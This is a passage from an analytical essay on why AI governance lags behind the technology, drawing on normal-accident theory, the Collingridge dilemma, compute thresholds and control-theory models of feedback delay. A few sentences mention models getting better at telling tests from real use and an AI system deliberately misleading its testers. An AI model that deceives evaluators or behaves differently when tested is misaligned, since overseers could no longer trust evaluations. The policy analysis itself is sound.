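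Readers have sometimes stated Perrow's thesis more strongly than he did. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality, writes in a summary that a major accident becomes more probable over time "regardless of steps taken to increase safety". In the 1981 article, Perrow accepted that backup systems and good training help to prevent accidents and limit the damage, and denied only that they could prevent every accident.

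Perrow's account of the missed warnings supports either side. In September 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had a faulty relief valve and cut back the emergency water, as operators later did at Three Mile Island. Davis-Besse was running at about nine percent of capacity, and its operators caught the problem before it damaged the core. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock and Wilcox, wrote a memo urging the company to warn other plants. Staff passed the memo around until a manager remarked at the water cooler that there was no problem. The company sent it out after the Three Mile Island accident, nineteen months after the engineer wrote it. Perrow thought that everyone had done their job and that only hindsight made this memo stand out, since utilities were sending the regulator about 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year. A reformer would say that the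 company took too long to forward the memo.

The political scientist Todd La Porte and his colleagues took the optimistic side. They studied organisations, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control, that did dangerous work with few accidents, and called them high-reliability organisations. They attributed this safety record to technical expertise, attention to small problems, readiness to learn and duplicated checks. On a carrier, at least three people control the setting of the gear that stops a landing plane, and the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018) argues that people and AI systems working together in high-risk settings must function as high-reliability organisations.

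Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). It was a hard case for Perrow because the safety record looked excellent. But Sagan found a history of close calls in formerly classified archives. One chapter is about a B-52 bomber that crashed near Thule air base in Greenland in 1968 with four hydrogen bombs on board. The plane was there as a backup for the base's early-warning radar. If the radar went silent, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. If the plane had hit the base, it could have knocked out the radar and the backup together, and commanders in America might have mistaken the silence for an attack.

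He largely sided with Perrow. In a summary of his research, also titled *Limits of safety*, he gives three reasons why safety has severe limits in such organisations. Extra safety devices often create hidden ways for several things to fail at once, tight coupling spreads failures quickly, and people's own narrow interests within the organisation get in the way of learning from accidents. The third reason is about incentives and is much less obviously permanent than the other two.

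The near-misses did not end the argument. Since no nuclear weapon had ever detonated by accident, they could be read as evidence of either luck or a robust system, as Leveson, Dulac and colleagues noted in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009). In *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* (2013), Silvast and Kelman conclude that Perrow's thesis does not appear to be refutable, because a clean record never rules out a future accident and an analyst can draw the boundaries of "the system" so that a given event does or doesn't count. They still think engineers should learn the theory, because society behaves as if it were false.

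Perrow made one checkable forecast, that American nuclear plants would have about sixteen more serious accidents or near-accidents in the following five years, but the total depends on what counts as a near-accident. Leveson and colleagues quote a footnote in his book where he admitted that he might have inferred how tightly coupled some systems were from how often they failed. Hopkins argues in *The limits of normal accident theory* that the theory's concepts are ill-defined and that it covers only a very small category of accidents.

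The most useful objection to Perrow for AI governance is that he treated design choices as fixed. Leveson and colleagues suggest that he generalised from American nuclear power, where one basic design was mandatory. They call this uniformity "a political artifact". Engineers can often choose how tightly to couple a system, and air traffic control is safe partly because its designers divided the sky into separate sectors and kept planes far apart. According to the *Book Review*, Perrow himself thought somewhat safer reactors were possible, since the main American designs were scaled-up submarine reactors, built to be light and responsive. Other features would survive any redesign, such as the heat that used fuel gives off for days after a reactor shuts down.

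The optimists' evidence also applies poorly to AI. La Porte's organisations had nearly complete technical knowledge and stable processes, and researchers watched the aircraft carriers in peacetime, when crews could cancel a flight in bad weather and lose little. AI developers have none of these advantages. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) compare AI developers with the organisations behind the *Challenger* disaster, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and warn that a company can complete every safety process and still cause a catastrophe. They call the dynamics structural but say people can still interrupt them.

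### What each side should expect to see

Perrow's critics could not conclusively test his claim, partly because he and they had not agreed in advance on what would count as evidence. The dispute over AI could easily go the same way. Someone who calls a technology too fast to govern because regulators fell behind it is repeating the circular reasoning Perrow admitted to. Reformers can also shield their view from failure by always blaming a framework that was not agile enough. Each explanation of the lag makes predictions if people agree beforehand on the permitted changes, the deadline and the tolerable risk.

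| Source of the lag | What to expect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The concept of governance | No rule is in force when the risk it covers appears | An existing rule handles a new risk adequately |
| Limits on knowledge and control | Well-funded, powerful regulators also fall harmfully behind | Such regulators keep fast-growing risks within the agreed limit for years |
| Incentives | Reforms by one country or company weaken when rivals don't follow | Strict rules last and reduce the overall risk without rivals joining |
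| Present design | Lags vary widely between institutions and shrink after reform | Reformed institutions stay as far behind as before |

Times varied widely in the American audit of workplace-safety standards, which suggests that design, or at least the difficulty of the subject, matters a great deal. But the structural claim is about the shortest achievable lag, and a risk that doubles every four months would grow about thirteenfold in the 15 months that even the quickest standard took. This gives the structural claim some support but doesn't prove it, because all those standards came from one agency under one set of laws.

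Companies' own safety policies offer a sharper comparison. A developer can rewrite its policy without a parliamentary vote or public consultation, and it sees its models before anyone else. If these policies keep up with the models while laws fall behind, slow public procedure is probably a large part of the problem. If the policies fall just as far behind, competition or ignorance becomes the better explanation, and faster legislation alone is unlikely to help much.

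Liu's proposals on robots offer another test. He accepts that labour institutions may fit the problem poorly even with good data, because they deal with jobs and firms while robots take over tasks within jobs. A country could introduce his deployment reports first and his rules on responsibility later, then see which shortens the lag.

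## The argument that knowledge of harm comes too late

The best-known version of this argument comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) quotes the book's two conditions for avoiding a technology's bad effects: somebody has to know that the technology does or will do harm, and it must still be possible to change it. Collingridge thought the two conditions rarely hold at the same time, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, people could easily change it but don't know what to change. By the time its effects are plain, control "has become costly and slow".

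His example was the car. In 1908 it was easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted what cars would do to the air. Decades later the pollution was obvious, but so many other things depended on cars that they had become very hard to change.

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An adequate rule requires knowledge of the harm.
2. That knowledge comes mostly from watching people use the technology.
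3. Use entrenches the technology, because other technologies, businesses and habits come to depend on it.
4. So by the time anyone can write an adequate rule, control has become costly.

If the first two premises are true, the lag can't be shorter than the time it takes for use to reveal the harm. The third premise makes it longer, since an entrenched technology takes longer to correct. The premises don't cover how much damage happens in the meantime, so the argument is more directly about whether the lag can be zero than whether it must be harmful.

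### Keeping decisions correctable

Collingridge gave up on predicting the effects of new technologies, but not on controlling the technologies. He looked for ways to limit the damage from mistakes. He called a decision "corrigible" if people can discover quickly and easily that it was wrong, and if the mistake does little damage and is easy to undo.

According to Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Collingridge wanted societies to keep several technical options open, choose designs that tolerate error, and prefer many small units to a few large ones with high fixed costs. He thought nuclear power, high-rise housing and the US space shuttle did not meet these criteria, because they took years to build and needed a lot of capital and specialised infrastructure. Keeping this flexibility means losing some of the savings that come with size.

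Croy objects that this remedy needs the very foresight that Collingridge rejected. Corrigibility costs money, and somebody has to decide how much to spend on it. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars, or known that it was worth paying. If people knew nothing about a technology's future, they would have no reason to prefer one path over another, but Croy thinks they usually know something. For example, the effects of the electric car were much easier to foresee in 1990 than those of the petrol car had been in 1908. He therefore recommends developing several alternatives at once and making sure that some of them are easy to correct.

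### The evidence dilemma

Recent reports on AI call a similar problem the *evidence dilemma*. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues write that governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, but may leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. The United Nations panel's July 2026 report puts more weight on timing. Policymakers need evidence to make important decisions, but may get it too late to make them. UN News' *AI explained* (2026), a summary for general readers, adds that the technology may already have changed by then.

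That last version differs from Collingridge's. He worried that a technology would become too rigid to change, whereas here it changes so fast that the evidence goes out of date. A government might have good studies of last year's chatbots and almost nothing on this year's agents, which can use software and act with little supervision. Making AI easier to correct would help with the problem Collingridge described but do little to keep the evidence current, which would require gathering it faster or slowing the pace of change.

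### The compute threshold

Rules based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, show how acting early can go wrong. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and gives its developer extra duties, if training took more than 10^25 operations. This measure was reasonable when negotiators settled the terms in December 2023, since most of the previous decade's progress had come from larger training runs. But it can miss the gains that developers have since made at inference, when a model answers.

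*Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass, but might take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or tries many answers. The second model would be as capable as one trained with ten times the EU threshold, but its own training compute would be only a tenth of that threshold. None of the threshold rules that the paper surveys imposes duties based on the compute used for inference.

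*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* raised this problem in March 2025, five months before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began. It also notes that many techniques for using extra inference compute stop helping after a while, so someone who ran a GPT-4-level model with 100,000 times the usual amount might waste most of it. The paper suggests keeping a high threshold, such as 10^26 operations, and adding a lower one, such as 10^24, for models further trained to use long inference well.

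The example supports Collingridge less than it first appears to. Researchers noticed the problem before the duties applied, and they did so by studying how models work rather than by observing harm. The Act also lets the Commission amend the threshold without a new law. So a rule based on early evidence will probably need revision, but legislators can plan for that.

### Harms that people foresaw

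The standard counterexample to the second premise is recombinant DNA, the technique of joining DNA from different sources. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes a 1971 summer school in Sicily where the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg lectured on combining DNA from a bacterial virus with DNA from a monkey tumour virus. About eighty people then discussed the possible hazards, before the experiments were published in 1972.

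According to *Trust in Science*, scientists worried most about experiments with genes for antibiotic resistance, bacterial toxins and sequences from cancer-causing viruses. But Berg and his colleagues wrote in 1974 that the new DNA might have properties that "cannot be completely predicted in advance".

*Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* reports that scientists then appealed for a voluntary moratorium on such experiments until an international conference could assess the risks. Individual scientists organised the conference, as Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) note in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, and it met at Asilomar in California on 24–27 February 1975. The participants agreed that researchers should consider containment when designing an experiment, and that the strength of the containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The research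 then went ahead under tighter laboratory rules, and the feared catastrophes did not happen.

It is unclear how much credit the precautions deserve. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a *UCLA Law Review* article that tests the Collingridge dilemma against some forty years of cases, lists recombinant DNA among the successes but says the scientists may just have been lucky. It also points to favourable circumstances. The researchers formed a small, close network, and public agencies funded much of their work and could attach conditions to it. Frontier AI has no comparable public funder. Private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, according to the United Nations panel.

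Even so, Asilomar counts against the second premise. The scientists had no evidence that use had caused harm, but they knew enough to justify a pause and a first set of rules.

AI developers have acted on similar suspicions. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. But testing before release misses many problems. In one study the report describes, researchers trained models to sound warmer, which made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about the same on standard tests as more reliable models. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a good test result may not show how a model will behave after release.

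The United Nations panel recommends more realistic tests, methods for examining a model's internal workings, and continuous monitoring after release. By recommending monitoring, the panel concedes part of Collingridge's point, because monitoring detects harm only once a model is in use. Forecasts based on past trends can also help by showing roughly how capable models will be in a year, but they are much less informative about which harm will come first.

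Some of the ignorance is also avoidable. Genus and Stirling mention a case from the 1930s in which the findings of one leading authority on lead came to set the wrong limit for safe exposure. AI developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up and how their models did on internal tests. They don't publish much of this, but a law could require them to.

### Acting without proof

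Regulators can often manage with less knowledge than the first premise requires. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation could not work out every way a system might fail, so they built in several layers of protection, through equipment, procedures and training, to keep one failure from leading to disaster. *Social Control of Technological Risks* credits this approach with both industries' good safety records. The approach worked partly because competent organisations ran a limited number of plants or standardised aircraft, and because hardly anyone opposed strict control.

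Frontier AI meets the condition about numbers, since only a few companies develop the most capable models, but strict control faces plenty of opposition. The article, which predates ChatGPT by several years, put AI in one of its hardest groups, alongside nanotechnology and synthetic biology. Each of these names covers many activities with different risks, so a rule for everything under one name easily covers too much or too little. For example, researchers had little trouble getting around clumsy attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research.

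The article also distinguishes harm that occurs in familiar ways from harm that occurs in new ways. When a new engine gives off a known pollutant, for example, regulators can use what they already know. Delays tend to be longer when the mechanism is new. Companies were already using chlorofluorocarbons on a large scale when chemists discovered in the 1970s that the chemicals destroy the ozone layer. By this standard, AI-assisted fraud should be relatively easy to govern, because courts and banks understand fraud. An AI system that deliberately misleads its testers is a newer kind of problem, and experience with older products is less helpful.

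### How firmly AI is entrenched

The third premise is truer of some kinds of AI than others. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, according to the United Nations panel, and it would be very hard to take it away from them. But most of them don't depend on one particular model. Developers replace their models often, and they can change or withdraw a model that runs on their own servers. A rule about the next model can therefore take effect without anyone having to rebuild an industry.

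Open-weight models are much harder to correct. Their developers publish the model's files, so anyone can download and run it. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall such a model after release, and that users can remove its safeguards more easily. They also warn that many applications in health care, finance and other fields rely on a small number of models. A fault in one of these models can spread to all the products built on it, and repairing the fault disrupts those products.

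Entrenchment doesn't make control impossible, either. Governments let millions of polluting cars onto the road and then made manufacturers clean them up. *Social Control of Technological Risks* calls this pattern a success only if nature is resilient enough to survive the delay.

All three premises are therefore most convincing for a fairly narrow class of dangers, where the harm is of a new kind, tests miss it, and people already have copies of the model. No framework could eliminate the lag in such a case. How much harm a short lag would do depends on how quickly someone could exploit the danger and whether there are other defences.

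### Anthropic's change of position

Acting early on partial knowledge will sometimes be a mistake. Biologists were already debating this in 1973, when Francis Black of Yale told a meeting at Asilomar that safety precautions would reduce the number of research grants and slow the search for ways to control cancer. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes him as saying that scientists who believed in that goal ought "to accept some risk". Acting on a false alarm wastes time and money. A rule that targets the wrong danger can be worse, because companies work hard to comply with it while the real danger goes unaddressed.

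In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warns that if a developer commits to a fixed list of requirements for future models, the ones that hardly matter may take up 95% of its compliance work, and some of the biggest risks may turn out to be missing from the list. He says Anthropic had this problem with its own voluntary safety policy. A law with the same faults would be harder to correct.

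Amodei cites the Collingridge dilemma to explain why Anthropic at first wanted the law to require only transparency from developers. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, the company thought AI might one day help people make biological weapons or behave dangerously itself, but it did not know exactly what form these risks would take or how best to test for them. Transparency laws would require developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results and to report serious incidents. Legislators could later use this evidence to write more precise rules. Anthropic supported such laws in California and New York in 2025 and in Illinois in early 2026.

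By June 2026 he thought this was no longer enough. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose abilities revealed serious cybersecurity risks. He now wants US law to require independent testing of models above a compute threshold. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks, much as aviation authorities can ground an unsafe aircraft.

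Amodei worries that the steps governments have begun to take are "at least a year out of step" with AI's progress, though this is his impression rather than a measurement.

Amodei's account fits the argument from late knowledge only in part. The discovery of what a model could do changed his mind, and he describes the resulting disruption to finance and infrastructure as potential, so the knowledge came before the worst of the harm. But no federal law in the United States yet required such tests, and Congress can take years to pass one. Amodei accepts that stricter measures may become necessary fairly soon, yet he doesn't want to "get ahead of ourselves" by adopting them now. Unless legislators prepare in advance, for example with pre-agreed triggers, the next danger could lead to the same delay. His proposal may also share the weakness of the EU's threshold if it counts only the compute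 used in training.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in AI regulation. Compulsory testing would apply to its competitors too, and a large developer can afford it more easily than a small one. Warnings about a model's dangerous abilities also advertise how capable it is. The earlier policy suited the company too, because publishing safety procedures costs much less than having a release blocked. But the new proposal would let the government block Anthropic's own models, and Amodei has since gone further and called for slower development.

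### What waiting is worth

Rinehart, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, bases his case for delaying AI bills on the *real option*, an idea from finance. A firm with the right, but no obligation, to build a factory can wait a year to find out whether there is enough demand before it spends the money. A government that delays a law keeps a similar option, because it can still decide later whether to act.

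Waiting for evidence before adopting a rule can cost less than acting now. Suppose a rule costs society C and fully prevents a certain harm. The danger is real with probability p, and the government will know whether it is real after a year. If it is, waiting allows harm worth h during that year. Acting now costs C, while waiting costs p(C + h) on average, because the government adopts the rule only if the danger is real. Waiting is therefore cheaper when h is less than C(1 − p)/p.

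| Chance that the danger is real (p) | Waiting is cheaper if the year's harm is below |
|---|---|
| 50% | the cost of the rule |
| 10% | 9 times the cost of the rule |
| 1% | 99 times the cost of the rule |

This is a respectable argument for patience about unlikely and moderate harms, but it depends on the government learning something during the year. If developers keep their test results secret, legislators may know no more at the end of it than at the start. Transparency laws therefore make waiting more valuable, and Amodei defends them partly as a way to keep options open.

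The case for waiting also depends on the rule costing no more next year than it does now, which Collingridge denied. Suppose the danger has a 50% chance of being real and a year of entrenchment doubles the cost of the rule. Waiting then costs as much on average as acting now if no harm occurs during the year, and more if any does. Legislators can strengthen the case for acting early by applying Collingridge's own remedy to the law itself and giving it an expiry date, so that a mistaken rule does less damage.

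The case for waiting fails most clearly when the harm is severe and irreversible. A rule that costs $1 billion is worth adopting now if there is a 1% chance that a year's delay could allow more than $99 billion of damage, and a bad pandemic would cost far more than that. A legislature can eventually repeal a bad law, but it can't bring back people who died while it waited for evidence. The United Nations panel makes the same point about AI, noting that "mistakes are not always reversible".

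Rinehart answers critics who say society can't safely wait by arguing that there is already plenty of law to use. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, in addition to consumer protection law and the power to recall products. This is a good answer for harms that existing law covers, such as fraud or discrimination. For existential risks, he argues that detection matters more than prevention. But detection is useful only while somebody can still act on it, and a product recall can't retrieve an open-weight model from everyone who has copied it. Tests of such a model have to reveal the danger before release, while the developer still controls the files.

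## The argument from delayed feedback

Regulators may fail to control a danger even when they know to watch it and can measure it, because each correction is based on a measurement that is already old. This argument comes from control engineering and, unlike the argument from late knowledge, gives a figure for how much delay is too much.

A feedback controller measures a quantity, compares it with a target and acts to reduce the difference, as a thermostat does with room temperature. Delay can make it overcorrect. In a shower with a long pipe, someone who finds the water cold turns up the heat, notices no change, turns it up again and gets scalded a few seconds later. A patient person avoids this by making small adjustments and waiting, which works because the water doesn't get colder while they wait. A danger that grows by itself gets worse during the delay, so small corrections fall behind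 it and large ones overshoot.

*Feedback delay* is the time from a change in a system until a correction based on that change takes effect. Lingenfelter (2026) applies the idea to AI in *When Governance Falls Behind*, calling governance "structurally behind" if observing, interpreting, deciding and acting together take longer than the technology takes to change materially. This condition is sensible, but it doesn't define how much change is material. A simple model gives a more definite answer.

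### The simplest model

Let x be the amount by which a risk exceeds the level that society accepts. Left alone, it grows at rate a, which means that it doubles every D = 0.69/a months. Regulators push it down in proportion to its value τ months earlier, with strength K. The rate of change of x is then

x′(t) = a·x(t) − K·x(t − τ).

Without delay, any K greater than a works, because the correction outpaces the growth. Delay also puts a ceiling on K. While x changes slowly, its value τ months ago was roughly x(t) − τ·x′(t). Putting this into the equation and collecting terms gives

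(1 − Kτ)·x′(t) ≈ (a − K)·x(t).

For x to shrink, K must be greater than a, but Kτ must also be less than 1, or the left side changes sign and x grows. Both conditions can hold only if τ is less than 1/a.

This argument is only a sketch, because the approximation fails when x changes quickly. *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay* (Kunisch and Rodrigues, 2025) gives the exact result. For a given K above a, the system is stable only up to a delay of arccos(a/K)/√(K² − a²). This maximum delay rises towards 1/a as K falls towards a, and shrinks towards zero as K grows. So no correction strength K can stabilize the system once the delay reaches 1/a, or about 1.44 doubling times. For a risk that doubles every four months, 1/a is about 5.8 months.

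| Strength of correction (K) | Longest delay it tolerates if D = 4 months |
|---|---|
| 1.1a | 5.4 months |
| 1.5a | 4.3 months |
| 2a | 3.5 months |
| 4a | 2.0 months |
| 10a | 0.9 months |

A tougher regulator therefore has to react faster than a gentle one, but a gentle one makes little progress. Even with no delay, a regulator with a strength of 1.1a would take 40 months to halve the excess.

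Suppose the delay is eight months. The excess quadruples before the first correction takes effect. To halt its growth at that point, regulators need a strength of 4a, but corrections that strong are stable only if the delay is less than two months. The corrections keep increasing for another eight months after the excess stops growing, because they follow its earlier growth. The risk then falls far below the accepted level, which in practice means needlessly harsh restrictions. Regulators respond to that eight months late too, and each swing is larger than the one before.

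The EU's quick 2026 amendment to the AI Act also took eight months. The limit on delay is stricter than the earlier gap formula, 2^(L/D), might suggest. If D is four months, a society may be able to tolerate the gap left by year-old rules, but its regulators could not control the risk with proportional corrections that arrive a year late.

### What a better controller gains

Proportional correction is crude because it uses a single old number. A controller with a memory can also take account of how fast the number has been changing and what corrections it has already made. Middleton and Miller (2007), in *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants*, worked out how much delay such controllers can tolerate if they must cope with every delay from zero up to the limit. For a single quantity that grows by itself at a steady rate a, the limit is 2/a, as Ringh, Karlsson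 and Lindquist (2018) restate it in *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation*. Better design can therefore double the permissible delay, to 2.9 doubling times, or 11.5 months for a risk that doubles every four months.

In practice the gain is smaller. In a worked example, the controllers that came close to the limit were very sensitive to errors in the assumed strength of their corrections, and Middleton and Miller did not intend them for practical use. A regulator rarely knows how much a new rule will reduce a risk, so it would have to stay well below the limit. But the limit applies only to linear controllers whose rule stays the same over time, and in theory controllers that vary their rule have no such upper limit.

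A controller can also cope with delay by predicting where the system will be when a correction takes effect. The one Kunisch and Rodrigues design estimates the present state, projects it forward by the length of the delay, adds the effects of corrections already on their way, and sets the next correction accordingly. A legislature does something similar if it writes rules for the models it expects in a year.

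Prediction would remove the limit on delay if the measurements were exact and the model perfect. But an error in today's estimate grows as fast as the risk does, by a factor of 2^(τ/D) over a delay τ, where D is the risk's doubling time. If the risk doubles every four months, the error becomes eight times larger over a year and 64 times larger over two. Corrections that have been made but haven't yet taken effect will reduce the risk but not this error.

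This gives a rough limit for predictive control. If regulators can measure the risk to within e and can tolerate a prediction error of E, the longest delay they can allow is D × log₂(E/e). Halving the measurement error gains them one doubling time, or four months in this example. Cutting it tenfold gains about thirteen months. If the risk starts doubling every two months, both gains halve.

Regulators can also get the growth rate wrong. If they plan for a doubling time of four months and the actual time is 3.6 months, they will expect the risk to grow 64-fold in two years, but it will grow about 102-fold. Forecasts of AI progress have sometimes gone wrong much sooner, as Cotra's did within two months.

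Who responds also matters. In *Controlling Smart Matter*, Hogg and Huberman studied materials containing many small sensors and motors. Their test case was a chain of parts that would buckle without constant correction. When each part responded only to its neighbours, communication was simple but distant problems were slow to register. Giving every part complete information was ideal but impractical for large systems. A hierarchy, in which each part combined its own reading with averages from wider areas, was a reasonable compromise, even with delays. The parallel with government is loose, but it supports letting a developer or a specialist regulator act on local evidence without waiting for a national body.

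### Delay in the first wave of COVID-19

The early months of the COVID-19 pandemic are a good real-world test, because the danger had a measurable doubling time and governments received daily figures. Casella (2020), in *Can the COVID-19 epidemic be controlled on the basis of daily test reports?*, fitted a simple epidemic model to outbreaks in four countries. Infections at first doubled every 2.5 to 3.4 days, but growth slowed before full lockdown, because of partial restrictions or changes in people's behaviour. The table shows the slower doubling times and how long new infections took to appear in official reports.

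| Outbreak | Doubling time shortly before lockdown (days) | Reporting delay (days) | Delay in doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 4.3 | 12 | 2.8 |
| Italy | 5.2 | 9 | 1.7 |
| France | 5.3 | 12 | 2.3 |
| United Kingdom | 5.8 | 10 | 1.7 |

All four delays were longer than the 1.44 doubling times that proportional correction can tolerate, though shorter than Middleton and Miller's limit. Governments needed another two to four days to decide and act.

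Nobody knew exactly how much a lockdown or a school closure would reduce infections, so Casella set a stricter standard that left a safety margin. The whole delay had to be less than 0.225 doubling times, or little more than a day. For a risk that doubles every four months, the same standard would allow about 27 days.

This ruled out most versions of mitigation, which meant letting the virus spread at a controlled rate while tightening or loosening restrictions in response to the figures. Britain followed such a policy until 16 March 2020. Casella concluded that mitigation was likely to be difficult or impossible if each infected person passed the virus to more than 1.1 others on average. Halving the delay would have raised this limit only to 1.2.

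Suppression could still work, because infections decline without fine adjustment if restrictions are strong enough for each infected person to infect fewer than one other. Delay does harm even then, because reported cases keep rising after the lockdown begins. In Casella's model, active cases in Italy peaked at eight times their level when lockdown began, and in France at ten times. A government that waits to lock down until its hospitals are half full has therefore waited far too long. Casella adds that these limits have not been proved for every possible policy.

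*Planning interventions in a controlled pandemic* (Galante, Ravazzi and colleagues, 2022) analysed a government that adjusts restrictions to keep new infections at a constant level. It found a critical delay of π/2 times the average infectious period, or 12.6 days for a period of eight days. Averaging the figures to smooth out noise could lower the limit to about eight days. Hospital numbers are less noisy than infection counts, but they arrive later. AI regulators face a similar choice between early test results, which are hard to interpret, and confirmed incidents, which are clearer but come after some of the harm.

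Some of the delay was biological, since people developed symptoms only after they had become infectious. Equipment shortages added to it, so test results often took days even though laboratories could in principle process a test in hours.

Decisions were slow as well. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report* estimates that England would have had about 23,000 (48%) fewer deaths in the first wave if the lockdown of 23 March had begun a week earlier. The inquiry's chair, Baroness Hallett, called the response "too little too late" (Ireland, 2025, *23,000 COVID deaths could have been avoided with earlier lockdown, inquiry finds*). According to the inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, it was clear by 13 March, ten days before the lockdown, that the true number of cases was several times higher than earlier estimates.

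The 23,000 figure comes from modelling, and critics dispute it. An article in UnHerd (2025) cites a meta-analysis finding that lockdowns reduced COVID deaths by just over 3% on average, and calls it "simply not credible" that one week could have nearly halved them. But an average over many lockdowns, early and late, is weak evidence about one week of rapid growth. With Casella's doubling time of 5.8 days, infections would have grown about 2.3-fold in that week, so a fully effective lockdown at its start would have prevented more than half of the later infections. This rough calculation makes a 48% reduction plausible, though the effect depends on how much people would have changed their behaviour without being told to.

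If the Inquiry is roughly right, Britain could have avoided a week of the lag with the institutions and knowledge it already had. An earlier lockdown would have saved many lives, even though the reporting delay would still have been too long to fine-tune policy.

### Simulated regulators

Viruses don't change their behaviour to exploit a weak regulator, but companies and users can. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, modelled a population whose members gain from risky behaviour but may be punished for it. The chance of punishment depends on how common the behaviour was some time earlier. Without delay, the population settles at a steady mix. Beyond a critical delay it swings back and forth. That delay is

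π / (2·C·x\*·(1 − x\*)·p′),

where C is the cost of punishment, x\* is the share of risky behaviour in the steady mix, and p′ is how sharply the chance of punishment rises with that share. A regulator that switches abruptly from tolerance to punishment can thus afford less delay than one that responds gradually.

Itkin then simulated 240 agents on a network, with three ways of making decisions. He counted a run as a "runaway" if risky behaviour passed a set threshold during large but bounded swings.

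| Type of agent | Effect of delay |
|---|---|
| Follows a fixed policy | No runaways at any delay |
| Reacts at once to the current level of enforcement | Stable without delay; runaways in 96% of runs at delays of eight steps or more |
| Learns from past rewards and punishments | Runaways in 66% of runs at a delay of 20 steps |

The agents that reacted at once took advantage of every quiet period, and the delayed crackdown came after they had all moved. Learning agents were more cautious because they remembered earlier punishments. But they were less stable even without delay, when only about 42% of their runs were stable. The comparison suggests that a slow regulator is most vulnerable to companies that watch enforcement closely and move as soon as it relaxes. Itkin calls his equation "a caricature, not a forecast", and cites a class of models by Iijima (2012) in which delay doesn't affect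 stability.

The critical delays that Itkin and Galante and colleagues found come from the simplest model with a = 0. In that case nothing grows by itself near the steady state, so for any delay, a gentle enough correction will work. A limit that no choice of correction strength can overcome appears only when the danger grows by itself. The structural claim therefore depends heavily on whether AI risk grows this way or mostly reflects how people respond to rules.

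Itkin's companion paper, *Selective Control under Noisy Perception* (2026), also gives the regulator imperfect information. Agents post harmless, productive or dangerous content, and the regulator punishes whatever an unreliable classifier flags as dangerous. The damage falls mostly on the few users who connect separate communities. When the classifier produced many false alarms, a score for governance failures involving these users rose from 0.039 to 0.088, while the overall usefulness of the content hardly changed.

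In this simulation, delay made behaviour unstable, while misclassification led the regulator to punish the wrong users and spare dangerous ones. The two effects were separate, so fixing one would not fix the other. This may not hold for AI risk in general. Itkin's regulator makes no forecasts, but when a regulator predicts exponential growth, delay multiplies its measurement errors. Itkin also mentions other models in which delay and noise reinforce each other.

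### Ashby's law

Writers on governance often cite another result from the study of control, the law of requisite variety, which the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Roughly, a regulator needs at least as many different responses as there are disturbances that call for different responses. Suppose twelve kinds of problem can arise, and no single response produces the same outcome for two of them. A regulator with three responses can then narrow the outcomes to four at best.

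The law concerns the range of a regulator's responses, not their speed. An agency with a tool for every problem can still act too late. The law also doesn't require regulators to be as complex as AI systems, because one response, such as withdrawing the model, may work for many different faults. The law is a good reason to give an AI regulator more options than a fine or a ban, but it is not evidence that governance must lag.

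### How well the analogy fits AI

AI poses several risks that may grow at different rates, such as help with cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and loss of control over AI systems. The simplest model treats them as one number that regulators can measure and push down. But a delay that is harmless for one risk may be far too long for another, and a combined index could stay flat while its most dangerous part grew. The measured doubling times are mostly for capability, which may not grow at the same rate as danger.

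Growth may also level off. If a risk that doubled every four months slowed to doubling once a year, the limit for proportional correction would rise from 5.8 months to about 17. Institutions that are too slow today might then be fast enough without any reform. But growth could instead speed up, which worries Lingenfelter because AI already helps to develop better AI. Procedures that a regulator had adjusted to the earlier pace would then fail.

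If delayed corrections were the main problem in AI governance, policy should swing between harsh restrictions and neglect. The EU's record doesn't fit this pattern well. It postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems because preparations were unfinished, not because it overreacted to old data. But this is weak evidence against the model, since few binding rules on AI have been in force long enough for such swings to appear.

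A more serious objection is that many rules don't work by proportional correction. A requirement to test every new model before release applies before anyone has measured any harm from that model. Engineers use the term *feedforward* for acting on an expected disturbance before its effects appear. Feedforward avoids the delay in observing harm, and a trigger agreed in advance can shorten the delay in deciding what to do. But both depend on someone having foreseen the danger, so the argument from late knowledge applies to them instead.

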